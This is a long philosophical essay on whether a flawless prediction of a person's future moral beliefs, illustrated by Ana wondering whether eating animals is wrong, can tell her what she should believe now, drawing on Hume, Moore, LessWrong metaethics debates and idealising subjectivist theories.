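# Whether a machine that predicts a person's ethical beliefs can guide what they should believe

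## What would such a machine predict, and what is it being asked to settle?

A prediction of someone's ethical beliefs describes what she thinks is right and wrong now, what she will think later, or what she would think in different circumstances. Ethics is about what is in fact right and wrong. If she sees the prediction while she is still making up her mind, the question is whether she can use it to decide what to believe. This question draws on metaethics, which studies what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true, and on epistemology, which studies knowledge and when a belief is justified.

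Suppose Ana eats meat and has begun to doubt whether she should. She has read a few arguments on each side and still can't decide. The machine predicts, without giving reasons, that in ten years she will believe that eating animals is wrong. Should she believe now that eating animals is wrong?

Professional philosophers are also divided on Ana's question. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a survey, completed by 1,785 academic philosophers in late 2020, that asked whether eating animals or animal products is permissible in ordinary circumstances. Ana's circumstances are ordinary, since she has other food and is asking about everyday dinners, not emergencies. Of those who answered, 48.0 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that both are permissible, 26.5 per cent would allow the products but not the animals, and 18.4 per cent would allow neither. In all,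 44.9 per cent thought it impermissible to eat animals, as did 48.74 per cent of specialists in normative ethics, the field that deals with what people ought to do. Long study of ethics evidently leaves people on both sides, so Ana cannot assume which way further thought would take her.

### Four things the machine might report

The machine might estimate what Ana believes today. This could tell her something new, because people misread their own minds, and she may be more convinced that eating animals is wrong than she admits. Epistemologists often describe confidence as a credence, a number from 0 (certain that a claim is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Ana would put her credence in this claim at about 0.4. A machine that considered how often she orders the vegetarian dish, and how cross she gets when her brother teases her about it, might put it at 0.6.

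In the example, Ana hears an *actual forecast*, which predicts the belief she will hold at a stated date. It reflects everything that happens to her before then, whether or not it bears on the ethics of eating animals. She may read a good book on the subject, or she may develop an allergy to red meat and find vegetarian principles easier to accept once they require no sacrifice. Hearing the forecast is one of these events, so a correct actual forecast already includes its own effect on her. The date matters because Ana may believe at forty-five that eating animals is wrong and no longer believe it at sixty.

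An *unheard forecast* predicts what she would come to believe if nobody told her the forecast. Once somebody tells her, it describes a life she will no longer lead.

An *idealised forecast* is a prediction of what Ana would believe after reflecting under specified conditions that are better than her real ones. Philosophers who use the idea have proposed many such conditions, including having all the relevant facts, vividly grasping what those facts are like for whoever lives through them, being consistent, and being free from bias. Anyone making an idealised forecast has to specify which conditions they assume, because Ana might reach one conclusion with full information about slaughterhouses and a different one after making all her principles consistent.

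These reports can all differ within one life. Today Ana is undecided about whether eating meat is wrong. If nobody told her the forecast, she would end up working in restaurants, give the matter little thought, and in ten years feel sure that there is nothing wrong with meat. Because she does hear it, she starts to read about farming and spend time with people who take the question seriously, and in ten years she is sure that eating animals is wrong. If she knew every relevant fact and had unlimited time to think, she would reach a third view, that it is wrong to eat an animal that suffered on a farm but permissible to eat one that lived well and died without pain. A machine could give any of these reports truthfully, but a true report could mislead Ana badly if she mistook it for one of the others.

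The reports will often agree. Bourget and Chalmers compared the answers that the same philosophers gave in 2009 and 2020, and most positions gained or lost less than two percentage points. Those are net figures, so equal numbers of people changing their minds in opposite directions would cancel out, and the 2009 survey did not ask about eating animals. Still, for someone whose opinions are settled, a forecast adds little to a report of what she believes today. Ana is interested in the forecast because her opinion is going to change.

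The reports also differ in how far anyone can check them. Ana can check a forecast of what she will actually believe by waiting ten years. If a forecast describes what she would believe without hearing it, nobody can check it once she has heard it, because the life it describes never takes place. Nobody can check a report of what she would believe after ideal reflection either, because nobody has ever completed such reflection.

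### What Ana wants to know

Whichever report the machine gives, it is a descriptive claim, a claim about how things are, were, will be or would be. Normative claims concern what is right or wrong, what is good or bad, or what someone ought to do or believe. "In ten years Ana will believe that eating animals is wrong" is a descriptive claim about Ana's mind, and someone who sees nothing wrong with eating animals can agree with it. Changing "believe" to "realise" adds a normative claim that is easy to miss, because Ana can realise that eating animals is wrong only if it is wrong. A forecast of her beliefs does not by itself support that added claim.

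In *Moral Testimony*, the philosopher Alison Hills (2013) draws a related distinction using the same subject. Nobody objects if Ana takes a friend's word on the non-moral question of whether animals can suffer. But Hills writes that it seems important to make up one's own mind on a moral question, such as whether Ana may eat them.

Sliwa's *Changing Minds and Hearts* quotes a case similar to Ana's that Hills had published earlier. Eleanor has always enjoyed meat and has recently realized that eating it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. She believes this because she knows the friend is trustworthy and reliable. Philosophers call this deference, which means adopting a belief because a source reports it, without relying on one's own view of the reasons. Sliwa notes that many philosophers find Eleanor's deference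 troubling but would not mind if she deferred to somebody about the tax code.

Ana's position is odder than Eleanor's. Eleanor's friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and if the friend is right, Eleanor has a true belief about meat. The machine predicts only that Ana will one day think eating animals is wrong. Even if the prediction is correct, she needs a further step to get from her future opinion to a conclusion about animals, and it is not obvious that there is such a step. Her worry therefore comes before the usual worry about moral deference. Eleanor can at least rely on someone else's moral opinion, while the only moral opinion available to Ana is one she does not yet hold.

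What Ana wants is the answer to a normative question, and there are two that she might be asking. One is whether eating animals is wrong. The other is what she is justified in believing about it, given the evidence and arguments she has. The answers can come apart. If she decided by tossing a coin, she might hit on the truth with no justification at all. She might also weigh every argument she could find, carefully and honestly, and end up with a false belief. Most philosophers seem to allow for that sort of respectable error. Of those who answered the relevant question in Bourget and Chalmers's survey, 70.2 per cent thought that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, and when two such people disagree about a plain matter of fact, one of them is both rational and mistaken. (The question was a general one and did not mention ethics.)

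The question "Should she believe it now?" is about justification. It is separate from whether she should give up meat tonight, since a person who remains unsure might abstain to be safe.

The forecast could affect what Ana is justified in believing in at least two ways. It might be evidence that a moral claim is true, if the process that will change her mind tends to lead people to true beliefs. Or facts about what she would believe might themselves make a moral claim true for her, which would connect the forecast more closely to the truth. Whether they can do so depends on what sort of thing a moral claim is.

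### Three accounts of moral claims

Moral realists hold that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. Realists agree on this much, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), but only some accounts add that the facts are independent of human thought. That addition matters for Ana, so "moral realism" will mean the stronger view that some ethical claims are true whatever anyone believes or would believe. Idealising subjectivists hold that the attitudes a person would have after idealised reflection determine what is right or valuable for her. On their view, Ana can be mistaken today through ignorance or confusion, but she could not be mistaken once she had finished reflecting, because the attitudes she would then have determine the answer. Expressivists hold that someone who calls an action wrong is expressing an attitude such as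 disapproval, not reporting a fact, even one about herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* illustrates the difference with dislike, which a person can express by saying that she dislikes something or by booing it. On some versions of expressivism, calling an action wrong is much more like booing. Most current expressivists also want to vindicate everyday moral practice, as van Roojen's *Expressivism* (2015) points out, so they do not conclude that moral argument is pointless.

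Ana's answer may depend on which of these views is true. If idealising subjectivists are right, an idealised forecast would report what makes a moral claim true. On the other two views, any forecast would have to matter to her for some other reason, if it matters at all.

She cannot look up the correct view. In the 2020 survey, 62.1 per cent of those who answered accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26.1 per cent towards anti-realism. The options were labels without definitions, so some of the realists may have had the weaker version in mind. On a more detailed question, 10.6 per cent favoured expressivism and 20.8 per cent favoured constructivism, which is roughly the view that moral truths depend on the standpoint or the reasoning of the people they apply to. Bourget and Chalmers did not list idealising subjectivism as an option. Constructivism is probably the closest option, but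 plenty of constructivists would reject idealising subjectivism.

People who give up realism don't have to welcome the machine. They might have to if, without moral facts that are independent of people, ethics could only be a study of oneself, because a perfect prediction of Ana's beliefs would then settle her ethical questions. But the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on why people who deny an objective ethical truth should bother with ethical philosophy, gives as his best guess that ethical thought is a very general form of deciding what to do. He remarks, as a first pass, that ethics "is not about self-prediction", since people can presumably make ethical errors that are predictable in advance. This is easy to accept when the forecast is of what Ana will actually believe, since she may be able to foresee that she will talk herself into something convenient. It is harder to say what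 a predictable error would be when the forecast is of what she would believe after ideal reflection, and an idealising subjectivist would say that there could be none.

Ana also has a practical reason to hesitate, since the machine may be wrong about her. Existing systems that predict moral judgements make mistakes, and a sensible person would discount their output accordingly. To set that worry aside, suppose for now that the machine never errs and that Ana knows this. An actual forecast then gives the belief she will hold on the stated date, if any forecast stays true once she has heard it. Unheard and idealised forecasts are right about what she would believe under the conditions they describe. If she would reach no single belief under those conditions, perhaps because the outcome would depend on which argument she happened to meet first, the machine reports that instead. We are supposing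 only that the machine is right about Ana, not that it is right about the ethics of eating animals.

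## Does a fact about what a person will believe settle what they should believe?

Even if the machine's prediction is correct, Ana has learned only a fact about her own mind. Many moral philosophers think that no such fact can establish by itself that something is right or wrong, and they usually trace this view to one paragraph of David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume complains that writers on morality start with claims about what is the case and then switch, without saying so, to claims about what ought to be. He thinks this change matters enormously. Because "ought" expresses something new, he argues, these writers should explain how it can follow from entirely different claims, and he finds it hard to conceive how it could.

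### From "is" to "ought"

Since the machine never errs, Ana can validly infer from the forecast that in ten years she will believe that eating animals is wrong, but she cannot infer that eating animals is wrong. An argument is valid when its premises could not be true while its conclusion was false, and here the forecast could be true even if eating animals were not wrong. Ana might make friends with vegetarians, enjoy their company and pick up their opinions, and those opinions might be mistaken.

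A forecast that a person will believe an act is wrong uses the word "wrong" only to describe the belief, so it doesn't establish that the person should hold that belief. Similarly, a historian who writes that the Aztecs believed the sun needed human blood isn't claiming that it did.

Ana could make the argument valid by adding a premise, such as that everything she will believe about ethics in ten years is true. To justify that premise, she could check her future beliefs one by one, but then she would have to settle the question about animals before she could use the argument to settle it. Otherwise she needs a general reason to trust whatever will change her beliefs over the next ten years, and the forecast does not provide one.

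Logicians have found exceptions to the rule that no "ought" follows from an "is". The best known comes from Arthur Prior's 1960 paper on the autonomy of ethics, and it can be adapted to Ana. From "Ana will believe that eating animals is wrong", she can validly infer "Either Ana will believe that eating animals is wrong, or eating animals is wrong". If this either-or claim counts as moral, she has derived a moral claim from a purely descriptive one. If it counts as descriptive, then it and another descriptive claim, that she will *not* believe that eating animals is wrong, together entail the moral claim that eating animals is wrong. So the rule fails in one case or the other, at least if every claim is either moral or descriptive.

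The exception doesn't help Ana. She can assert the either-or claim only because its first half, the forecast, is true, and this leaves the moral half about animals as uncertain as before. To infer the moral half, she would have to deny the forecast, which she knows is correct.

Hume's passage has another limitation. In the paragraph just before it, he says that when you call an action vicious, you mean only that your nature gives you a feeling of blame when you contemplate it. Scholars disagree about how literally to take this, but on a literal reading, Ana's claim that "eating animals is wrong" reports her own feelings, and a machine that could read those feelings could confirm it. Someone who thinks that moral words describe the speaker's psychology will deny that there is a gap between facts about Ana's psychology and her moral claims. To answer that person, Ana needs a reason to think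 that moral words mean something else.

### Moore's open question

G. E. Moore offered such a reason in *Principia Ethica* (1903). One definition he considered is that "good" means "what we desire to desire". If that were correct, anyone who understood the words and knew that we desire to desire something would already know that it was good, just as anyone who knows that Tom is an unmarried man knows that he is a bachelor. But a person can know that we desire to desire something and still sensibly ask whether it is good, so Moore concluded that the two expressions differ in meaning. He thought that this argument, known as the open question argument, would defeat every attempt to define "good" in other terms.

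The machine could settle Ana's question if "wrong" meant "what I will believe to be wrong in ten years". But then "I will believe in ten years that eating animals is wrong, but is it wrong?" would be as silly as "I will believe it in ten years, but will I believe it in ten years?" The first question is sensible, and it is roughly what Ana wondered when she heard the forecast. The definition also contains the word it is meant to define, which starts a regress if Ana tries to apply it. Changing the definition to "what I will disapprove of in ten years" removes the repetition, but "I will disapprove of it in ten years, but is it wrong?" is just as open a question.

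People can ask a similar question about everybody's beliefs at once. In *The Meaning of Right*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky addresses readers who wonder whether the true morality might be so different from what human beings now believe that human life might have no value or even negative value. Readers who can entertain this strange thought are not using "right" as shorthand for what people believe.

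Moore's argument has well-known problems. William Frankena objected in 1939 that it assumes what it has to prove. Someone who accepts a definition will not find the question open, so insisting that it is open just means rejecting the definition. A question can also be open to someone even when the definition is correct. For example, a child who can pick out circles may still wonder whether every point on a circle is the same distance from the centre.

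These objections protect subtle definitions better than crude ones, and "what I will believe to be wrong in ten years" is crude. If "wrong" meant that, Ana could never predict that she would hold a false moral belief in ten years, but people often make such predictions. A law student may expect that a decade of working for a tobacco company will mistakenly persuade him that the work isn't wrong. The definition also uses ten years rather than twenty-five, and nothing about the word "wrong" explains that choice.

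A forecast of what a person would believe after ideal reflection is a harder case. Philosophers disagree about whether the truth of such a belief would still be an open question, and some define rightness in a way that settles it.

### Bob's water, a bet and a digit of pi

In 2011 contributors to LessWrong, an online forum Yudkowsky had founded, argued about whether moral claims reduce to claims about what people would conclude. Yudkowsky's *The Meaning of Right* ties "right" to a particular computation, roughly the one a person's moral thinking would carry out if she could take it much further. Will Sawin disagreed in "A Defense of Naive Metaethics". He wanted readers to share the intuition that "I ought to do this" means something other than "I think I ought to" or "I would think I ought to if I were smarter".

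Sawin asks what "water" means in the language of a man called Bob. It does not mean "whatever Bob would decide is water, given all the time and resources he wanted", although that description may well fit all and only the things that are water. Bob could study chemistry and send samples to a laboratory, and by the end he would presumably call something water only when it was. But when Bob says there is water in the kettle, he is talking about the kettle, not about a decision he might reach after years of study. He will also agree that the Atlantic would have been full of water even if he had never been born and so had never decided anything.

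The example assumes, in the machine's favor, that Bob's final decision always matches the truth. Its only point is that a claim about his decision still doesn't mean the same as a claim about water. The forecast Ana has heard lacks that guarantee of truth, because she won't have all the time and resources she wants over the next ten years.

Sawin also uses an imagined bet to distinguish "the sign is red" from "I believe the sign is red." The two are easy to confuse because a sincere speaker will usually accept both or neither. Suppose a red lamp shining on a white sign fools the person betting. He would lose a bet that the sign is red but win a bet that he believes it is red.

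Ana would also value bets on the two claims differently. Imagine one ticket that pays £10 if she believes in ten years that eating animals is wrong, and another that pays £10 if eating animals *is* wrong, as judged by somebody who knows the moral truth, if there is one. The machine that forecasts her belief never errs, so the first ticket is worth the full £10 to her, ignoring the wait. Before she takes account of the forecast, her credence that eating animals is wrong is about 0.4, so the second ticket is worth about £4. If the two claims meant the same, it would be a mistake to price the tickets differently. Perhaps the forecast is a reason for her to raise her price for the second ticket to £5, or even £9, but she would have to work out how much to raise it, which she would not need to do if the claims were the same.

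Wei Dai, a computer engineer who took part in the same discussions, gives a parallel from arithmetic. Hardly anyone has an opinion about the trillionth digit of pi. But a process that extrapolated people's estimates, by finding out what they would say if they learned more mathematics and had as much time and paper as they needed, could well arrive at the correct digit. The phrase "the trillionth digit of pi" would still be about the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter, which doesn't depend on anyone's estimates, so it wouldn't mean "the digit that this process would produce".

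Dai's example is about meaning, but in it the extrapolation also gets the right answer. Someone who wanted the digit and had no other way to find it would be sensible to use the process. Mathematicians could also check its answer, because computers calculated pi past its trillionth digit in 2002. This check is possible because mathematicians agree on what pi is and which methods calculate it, whereas there is no comparable agreement on how to work out whether eating animals is wrong.

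In "Another Argument Against Eliezer's Meta-Ethics", also from 2011, Dai supposes that Yudkowsky uses "right" to refer to what an idealised version of himself would conclude, and asks what the idealised version means by the word. He may have stopped using it, but that is implausible for someone whose task is to think about morality. If he means the same as the real Yudkowsky, then he is asking what he himself will conclude when he asks what is right, which is circular. If he means something different, then a better-informed Yudkowsky has abandoned the real one's account of the word, which is a good reason for the real one to abandon it too.

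The circle might be harmless. Making a decision is circular in a similar way, because whichever option a person settles on will be the one he has decided on, yet he can still decide. But then the idealised thinker would be choosing what is right, whereas Ana had hoped to discover what is right.

### Meaning and reference

Luke Muehlhauser thought that disputes over the meaning of moral words were mostly a distraction. *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism*, a post in his metaethics series for the forum, opens with the philosopher Peter Singer's remark that disputes over the definition of morality raise no really significant issues. Muehlhauser then takes up the puzzle about whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody hears it. It does if "sound" means vibrations in the air, but not if it means an experience in somebody's brain. Once people say which they mean, they have nothing left to argue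 about.

Muehlhauser would treat moral words the same way. If Ana calls a practice "wrong" and means that it causes more suffering than it prevents, she should look at farms. If she only means that she will disapprove of it in ten years, she should ask the machine. She might reply that she means neither, nor any other fact that physics or logic could capture. Muehlhauser holds that an ought-claim that reduces to nothing physical or logical fails to refer. Its words have a meaning but refer to nothing in the world, like "phlogiston", the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning wood gave off.

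This is a serious objection to the view that there are irreducible moral facts, but it doesn't show that the machine's forecast can guide what Ana should believe. If "wrong" fails to refer, then it isn't true that eating animals is wrong, and the machine is predicting that Ana will form a mistaken belief. The forecast would settle her question only if "wrong" referred to a fact about her future beliefs, and hardly anyone uses the word that way.

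Sawin is less worried than Muehlhauser about a word that refers to nothing in the physical world. He points out that someone who considers his options and decides what to do is already interested in what he ought to do. Sawin reasons this way himself and finds that nothing goes wrong. That is a fair account of how people deliberate, but a believer in phlogiston could also have reasoned for years without noticing a problem.

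A commenter called torekp made a more damaging reply to Sawin, arguing that a reduction only has to get the reference right. A word's reference is the thing it picks out in the world, and expressions with different meanings can have the same reference. People who understood both "the morning star" and "the evening star" still had to discover that both are Venus. So even if Sawin is right that "wrong" doesn't mean "what Ana would decide is wrong", the two could still refer to the same property.

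Many moral realists rely on the same distinction. Naturalist realists identify moral properties with natural properties, the sort that the sciences study, and their view was the most popular answer to the more detailed question about metaethics in Bourget and Chalmers's survey. In the 1980s, Richard Boyd and others developed a version modelled on the discovery that water is H2O. Nobody could have discovered that by thinking about the word "water", and "Is water H2O?" was an open question until chemists answered it. Boyd suggests that goodness might turn out to be a cluster of things that satisfy human needs, although "good" doesn't mean that. Neither Moore's argument nor the example of Bob's water can rule this out.

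Even if the naturalists were right, an actual forecast would not settle what Ana should believe. The properties they have in mind usually concern suffering or needs, and her future opinion is a separate natural fact. For the forecast to settle the matter, wrongness would have to be identical with being what she will believe wrong. If water is H2O, then nothing could be water without being H2O, and likewise nothing could be wrong without Ana coming to believe it wrong. But a different job or a blow to the head could change what she will believe in ten years without changing anything about the animals. Anyone who accepted the identity would have to say that the blow to the head had made it permissible to eat them. So "wrong" neither means nor refers to what Ana will actually believe wrong. Careers and head injuries would not have the same influence on an idealised forecast, so torekp's reply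 has more force there.

Moral words may not work like "water". In the early 1990s Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons adapted a thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. When the inhabitants say "water", they are referring to their own liquid, and a visitor from Earth who understood this would not think they were wrong about H2O. In Horgan and Timmons's version, the inhabitants' use of "right" depends on a different natural property than ours does. They think a visitor who learned this would still think he disagreed with the inhabitants about what is right.

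Ana and her older self could be in the same position. Suppose her use of "wrong" depends on cruelty today and will depend on killing in ten years. If "wrong" worked like "water", the two Anas would be talking about different properties, and the forecast would not bear on the question she is asking now. But it seems more natural to say that she will change her mind. Naturalists have answers to this, some of which involve other theories of how words refer, but the comparison with water is less secure than it first looks.

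### The brain as an instrument

Vladimir Nesov, another contributor, accepts that moral claims are not about anyone's brain, but he treats the brain as a fallible instrument for finding out moral facts, as a calculator is for facts of arithmetic. When a calculator shows 391 for 17 × 23, the display isn't what makes 391 the right answer, and "17 × 23" doesn't mean "what this calculator shows". People use calculators because they are nearly always right, and stop trusting one that starts to give odd results. If Nesov is right, the forecast predicts the reading that Ana's brain will give in ten years.

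The comparison works only if there is something for her brain to read, because otherwise its readings cannot be accurate. Carlsmith, discussing whether people should prefer a simple description of their own values, asks why anyone who denies that there is a truth to be found would import "map-making norms into a domain with no territory". Someone who also denies this could question Nesov's instrument on the same grounds.

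If there are moral facts, Ana still has to find out how reliable her instrument is. She can test a calculator on sums she can do by hand, or compare it with another calculator. The near-even split among philosophers over eating animals is in effect such a comparison, and if the question has a single answer, many of the philosophers' instruments are giving the wrong one.

That is a reason to be cautious about the forecast, not to discard it. Hume, Moore and Sawin give Ana good grounds for denying that the forecast entails the claim about animals or means the same thing, but ordinary evidence can support a claim without doing either. "The barometer is falling" neither means nor entails that a storm is coming, yet sailors take in sail because they have seen the two go together often enough. Ana has no such record of her moral beliefs turning out true, so she has to ask what will change her mind,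 and whether it would still have done so if there were nothing wrong with eating animals.

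## What if being right just is being what the person would believe after ideal reflection?

Ana needs to ask what will change her mind about eating animals only if its wrongness is separate from her opinion of it. Some philosophers deny that the two are wholly separate. They agree that a blow to the head can't make eating animals permissible. But they think that what is right, or what is good for a person, depends on how somebody would respond to it after reflecting well enough, and that there is no further fact beyond that response. If they are correct, a prediction of what somebody would believe after ideal reflection is a prediction of what is right, rather than just evidence about it.

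Their theories differ over who reflects, under what conditions, and what the reflection produces, which is more often a feeling or a desire than a belief.

### From the ideal observer to Ana's own outlook

Firth (1951), in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*, proposed that to call an act wrong is to say that any ideal observer would react to it with something like a feeling of disapproval. An ideal observer knows every non-moral fact and can imagine all of them vividly. He is consistent, has no stake in the matter and no particular attachments, and is otherwise a normal human being. His reaction could not be the belief that the act is wrong, because Firth would then have explained wrongness in terms of a belief about wrongness.

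Even with all the facts, Ana would still like her dinners and be fond of her brother, so a forecast of how a well-informed Ana would feel might not match how the ideal observer would feel. But Firth's theory has the advantage that Ana and her brother are arguing about the same thing when they disagree. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends the theory on this ground. If "wrong" referred to each speaker's own psychology, Ana and her brother could both be right and would not really disagree. Firth's standard is the same for every speaker. It is also about how an observer *would* react, so no such observer has to exist.

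In 1986, Peter Railton turned the ideal figure into an adviser. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and wants a glass of milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A version of Lonnie who knew everything about his body and situation, and reasoned without mistakes, would want the real Lonnie to want clear fluids. For Railton, what is good for a person is whatever such a version of him would want him to want in his actual situation. An informed Ana might want the real Ana to give up meat for the sake of her heart, but that would show only that giving it up is good for Ana. Railton's account of moral rightness counts the interests of everyone affected equally, so a forecast about Ana alone would not answer her question on his theory either.

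David Lewis (1989) held that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, and that to value a thing is to desire to desire it. The conditions are fairly modest. Sobel (2009) points out in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that Lewis requires perfectly accurate imagination, not knowledge of every fact. Ana would imagine as fully as possible what it is like to want meat and not to want it, along with what follows from each, and find out whether she wants to have that desire.

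Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), added a requirement of coherence. On his account, a person has reason to do what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational, with all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and a unified set of desires. Smith expected all fully rational people to want the same things for the same circumstances. If he was right, a forecast about a fully rational Ana would also hold for her brother. If fully rational people would still want different things, Smith's account implies that there are no reasons of the kind morality claims to provide.

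Sharon Street, a constructivist, does not expect people to converge. On her view, a judgement about what Ana has reason to do is true if it withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of Ana's other judgements about reasons, given the non-moral facts. If Ana thinks it wrong to cause great pain for a small pleasure, and her dinners do that, then she is committed to giving them up, whether or not she ever notices. The reflection would yield a judgement, which is close to a belief, but nobody has to carry it out. Ana's outlook commits her to conclusions roughly as axioms commit a mathematician to theorems she hasn't proved. A machine that predicted only where Ana's thoughts would wander would therefore be no guide to what she has reason to do. Street also accepts the unwelcome consequence that a perfectly consistent Caligula who values torturing people for fun would be making no mistake.

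The machine in Ana's story reports beliefs, but simplifying all these theories to say that an act is wrong if Ana would believe it wrong once she had full information creates the circularity that Wei Dai pointed out. A fully informed Ana who asked whether eating animals is wrong would only be asking what she was about to conclude. Theories based on disapproval or desire have this problem less, because a person can notice that she disapproves of something or wants it without first asking whether she ought to.

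### A fixed standard and a pill

In 2004 Yudkowsky applied the idea to humanity as a whole, proposing that the builders of a very powerful AI should make it act on people's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. The reflection produces wishes rather than beliefs and includes everyone, so Ana's view of animals would be one among billions. Readers objected that the extrapolated wishes might not agree, since someone's mood when she hears an argument can affect whether she accepts it. Yudkowsky had allowed for some of this, because he wanted the AI to act only where the wishes cohered. Someone could accept his proposal about what an AI should do without thinking that rightness consists in what people would want.

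In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky makes a separate claim about rightness. He writes that if somebody slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, it still would not be right to kill people. He compares two ways of using the word "sexy". People usually let it vary with the beholder, so to apply it you need to know who is looking as well as who is being looked at. But you could also use "sexy" for whatever satisfies one particular taste, even if the person who has that taste later changes. Yudkowsky uses "right" in this fixed way, for a standard that depends on whether anyone died, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives and much else, including the arguments that would move him if he heard them. The pill would change his desires but not the standard, just as a change in the person counting seventeen stones would not change the fact that seventeen divided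 by five leaves a remainder of two.

Ana can take a milder pill that would remove all her concern for animals. The machine predicts that if she takes it, she will be certain there is nothing wrong with eating meat. If the wrongness of eating meat changed with her attitudes, she could make it permissible by taking the pill first. On Yudkowsky's account, eating meat would still be wrong, and she would only have stopped caring about it.

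That is the right result, but it is easier to get than it seems. Lewis considered the same device, tying "value" to the dispositions we actually have, and thought it made the worry harder to express but didn't remove it. People born with the pill's effects would have a word that sounded like "right" but referred to *their* fixed standard. They could say, as confidently as Yudkowsky, that no pill would alter it. Fixing the standard protects Ana from later changes in herself, but doesn't assure her that she started with the right one.

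The pill is also an easy case because nobody would mistake it for an argument. Yudkowsky's standard includes the arguments that would sway a person, so it matters whether a distressing film about slaughterhouses is an argument or works more like a pill. He says the standard also includes what counts as an argument, but no one can write the standard down. He tells readers they will have to argue it out, and can't use his account to settle debates unless they can build the kind of AI he has in mind. Ana's machine would be something like that AI if it could distinguish the arguments that would sway her from influences that work like the pill.

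### Why the actual forecast still settles nothing

None of these theories gives authority to the forecast Ana heard. In ten years she will believe that eating animals is wrong, but she may believe it because of a documentary whose worst scenes were staged. She may have given in to a vegetarian partner after years of arguing when she was too tired to think. A company that sells plant-based sausages may have worked out which pictures make people like her feel guilty. In each case the forecast would be correct, but she would not have met the conditions that Firth, Railton and the others require. A fully informed, rested and unmanipulated Ana might also believe that eating animals is wrong, but the machine didn't predict what she would believe under those conditions.

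An idealised forecast would give Ana more guidance, but only to the extent that she accepts a theory on which being right just is being what she would believe after ideal reflection. Suppose the machine predicts that she would disapprove of eating animals after ideal reflection, and she has a credence of 0.3 that this would make it wrong. Suppose also, for simplicity, that on every other view the forecast leaves her credence that eating animals is wrong unchanged at 0.4. Her new credence should be 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4, which is 0.58. She now leans towards thinking that eating animals is wrong, entirely because of a theory she thinks is probably false.

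So it matters to her how well the theory stands up.

### Enoch's watch

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asked what justifies these philosophers in appealing to ideal conditions at all. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check your watch's battery, because the time is independent of the watch and a flat battery will make the reading wrong. If the reading on your watch *made* it that time, checking the battery would be pointless, because whatever the watch showed would be correct. Similarly, a realist has a good reason to prefer Ana's opinion when she is informed and calm, because she is then more likely to see what is true independently of her opinion. An idealising subjectivist can't give that reason, because he thinks there is no truth for her to see until she has responded.

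Enoch allows that idealised desires may give more believable answers than actual ones. Lonnie wants milk, for example, but nobody wants to say that it is good for him. But he argues that a philosopher who starts with actual desires and adds conditions until the results improve is using some other idea of what is good to decide when to stop. Carlsmith has a similar complaint about people who deny an independent moral truth but say that the truth is whatever their inquiry ends in. On their view, if the inquiry veered towards maximising the number of bricks and stayed on that course, maximising bricks would be right.

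Sobel replied that there is a better reason to idealise. A desire based on a false picture of something is, in a sense, not a desire for that thing as it really is. He compares idealising to a careful test of which ice cream somebody likes best. The testers cleanse her palate between samples, make sure that she is equally hungry each time and vary the order, in case the toothpaste she used that morning spoils the first flavour. They are trying to let her taste each flavour as it is, which doesn't require any prior idea of which one she *ought* to prefer. There is a fact about whether she has tasted them that way, but it isn't a fact about value. In larger choices, full information likewise lets a person respond to the options as they really are.

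Enoch had also argued that subjectivists should start from actual desires, because the attraction of their view is that a person's good can't be alien to her. Sobel replies that people ask locals where to eat, and don't feel that the desires they form on hearing the answer belong to someone else. Enoch published a rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel's answer seems to work for ice cream, and for the part of Ana's question that resembles it. If she wants a pork chop because she pictures a pig in a meadow, and the pig spent its life in a shed, then the chop on her plate is not quite what she wants. That explains why she should have the facts, but not why she should be calm when she considers them, or impartial between herself and the pig. A person who sees a slaughterhouse exactly as it is can be horrified or calm, and choosing the calm reaction as the one that counts looks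 like a moral decision made before the reflection starts. Sobel confined his defence to well-being, where impartiality isn't wanted.

Enoch left open another way out. A philosopher might admit that everyday moral thinking assumes independent moral facts, deny that there are any, and offer idealised attitudes as the best available replacement. He wouldn't have to explain how idealising fits everyday moral thinking, because he means to revise it. But Ana was asking whether eating animals is wrong in the everyday sense, and he would be answering a different question that he thinks she should ask instead.

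### First kisses and bad losers

Sobel now defends informed desires, but in the 1990s he and Connie Rosati were among the sharpest critics of the idea. An adviser who compares the lives open to a person has to know what each would be like to live, and Sobel argued that nobody could know this about all of them. In his example, someone who had already sampled many possible first kisses could not experience the next one the way a person who had never kissed anybody would.

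Living one of Ana's possible lives can also keep her from experiencing another as she otherwise would. In one, she has never eaten meat and the smell of bacon disgusts her. In another, she grew up over a butcher's shop and the same smell reminds her of Sunday mornings. After living the second life, she can't feel the first one's disgust, or at least not as someone who has never lived the second. Rosati thought the problem went deeper, because what someone can appreciate depends on her character, and a person able to appreciate every possible life would hardly be Ana any more.

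One reply is to give Ana amnesia. She lives the first life, forgets it, lives the second, forgets that, and at the end remembers everything at once. But remembering everything at once is a further, very strange experience, and the Ana who has it may look back on her disgust at bacon as a curiosity, which is not how it felt. A more modest reply is that a person needs only the information that bears on the choice. This works well for Lonnie, who needs to know about milk and dehydration, not about every life he might have led. It is harder to limit the information when the choice is about eating animals, because the pig's life bears on it too. Firth's observer has to imagine vividly what the pig goes through while otherwise remaining a normal human being, and it isn't clear that anyone could do both. Even so, Sobel thought in 2009 that informed desire gives the most plausible account of well-being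 available.

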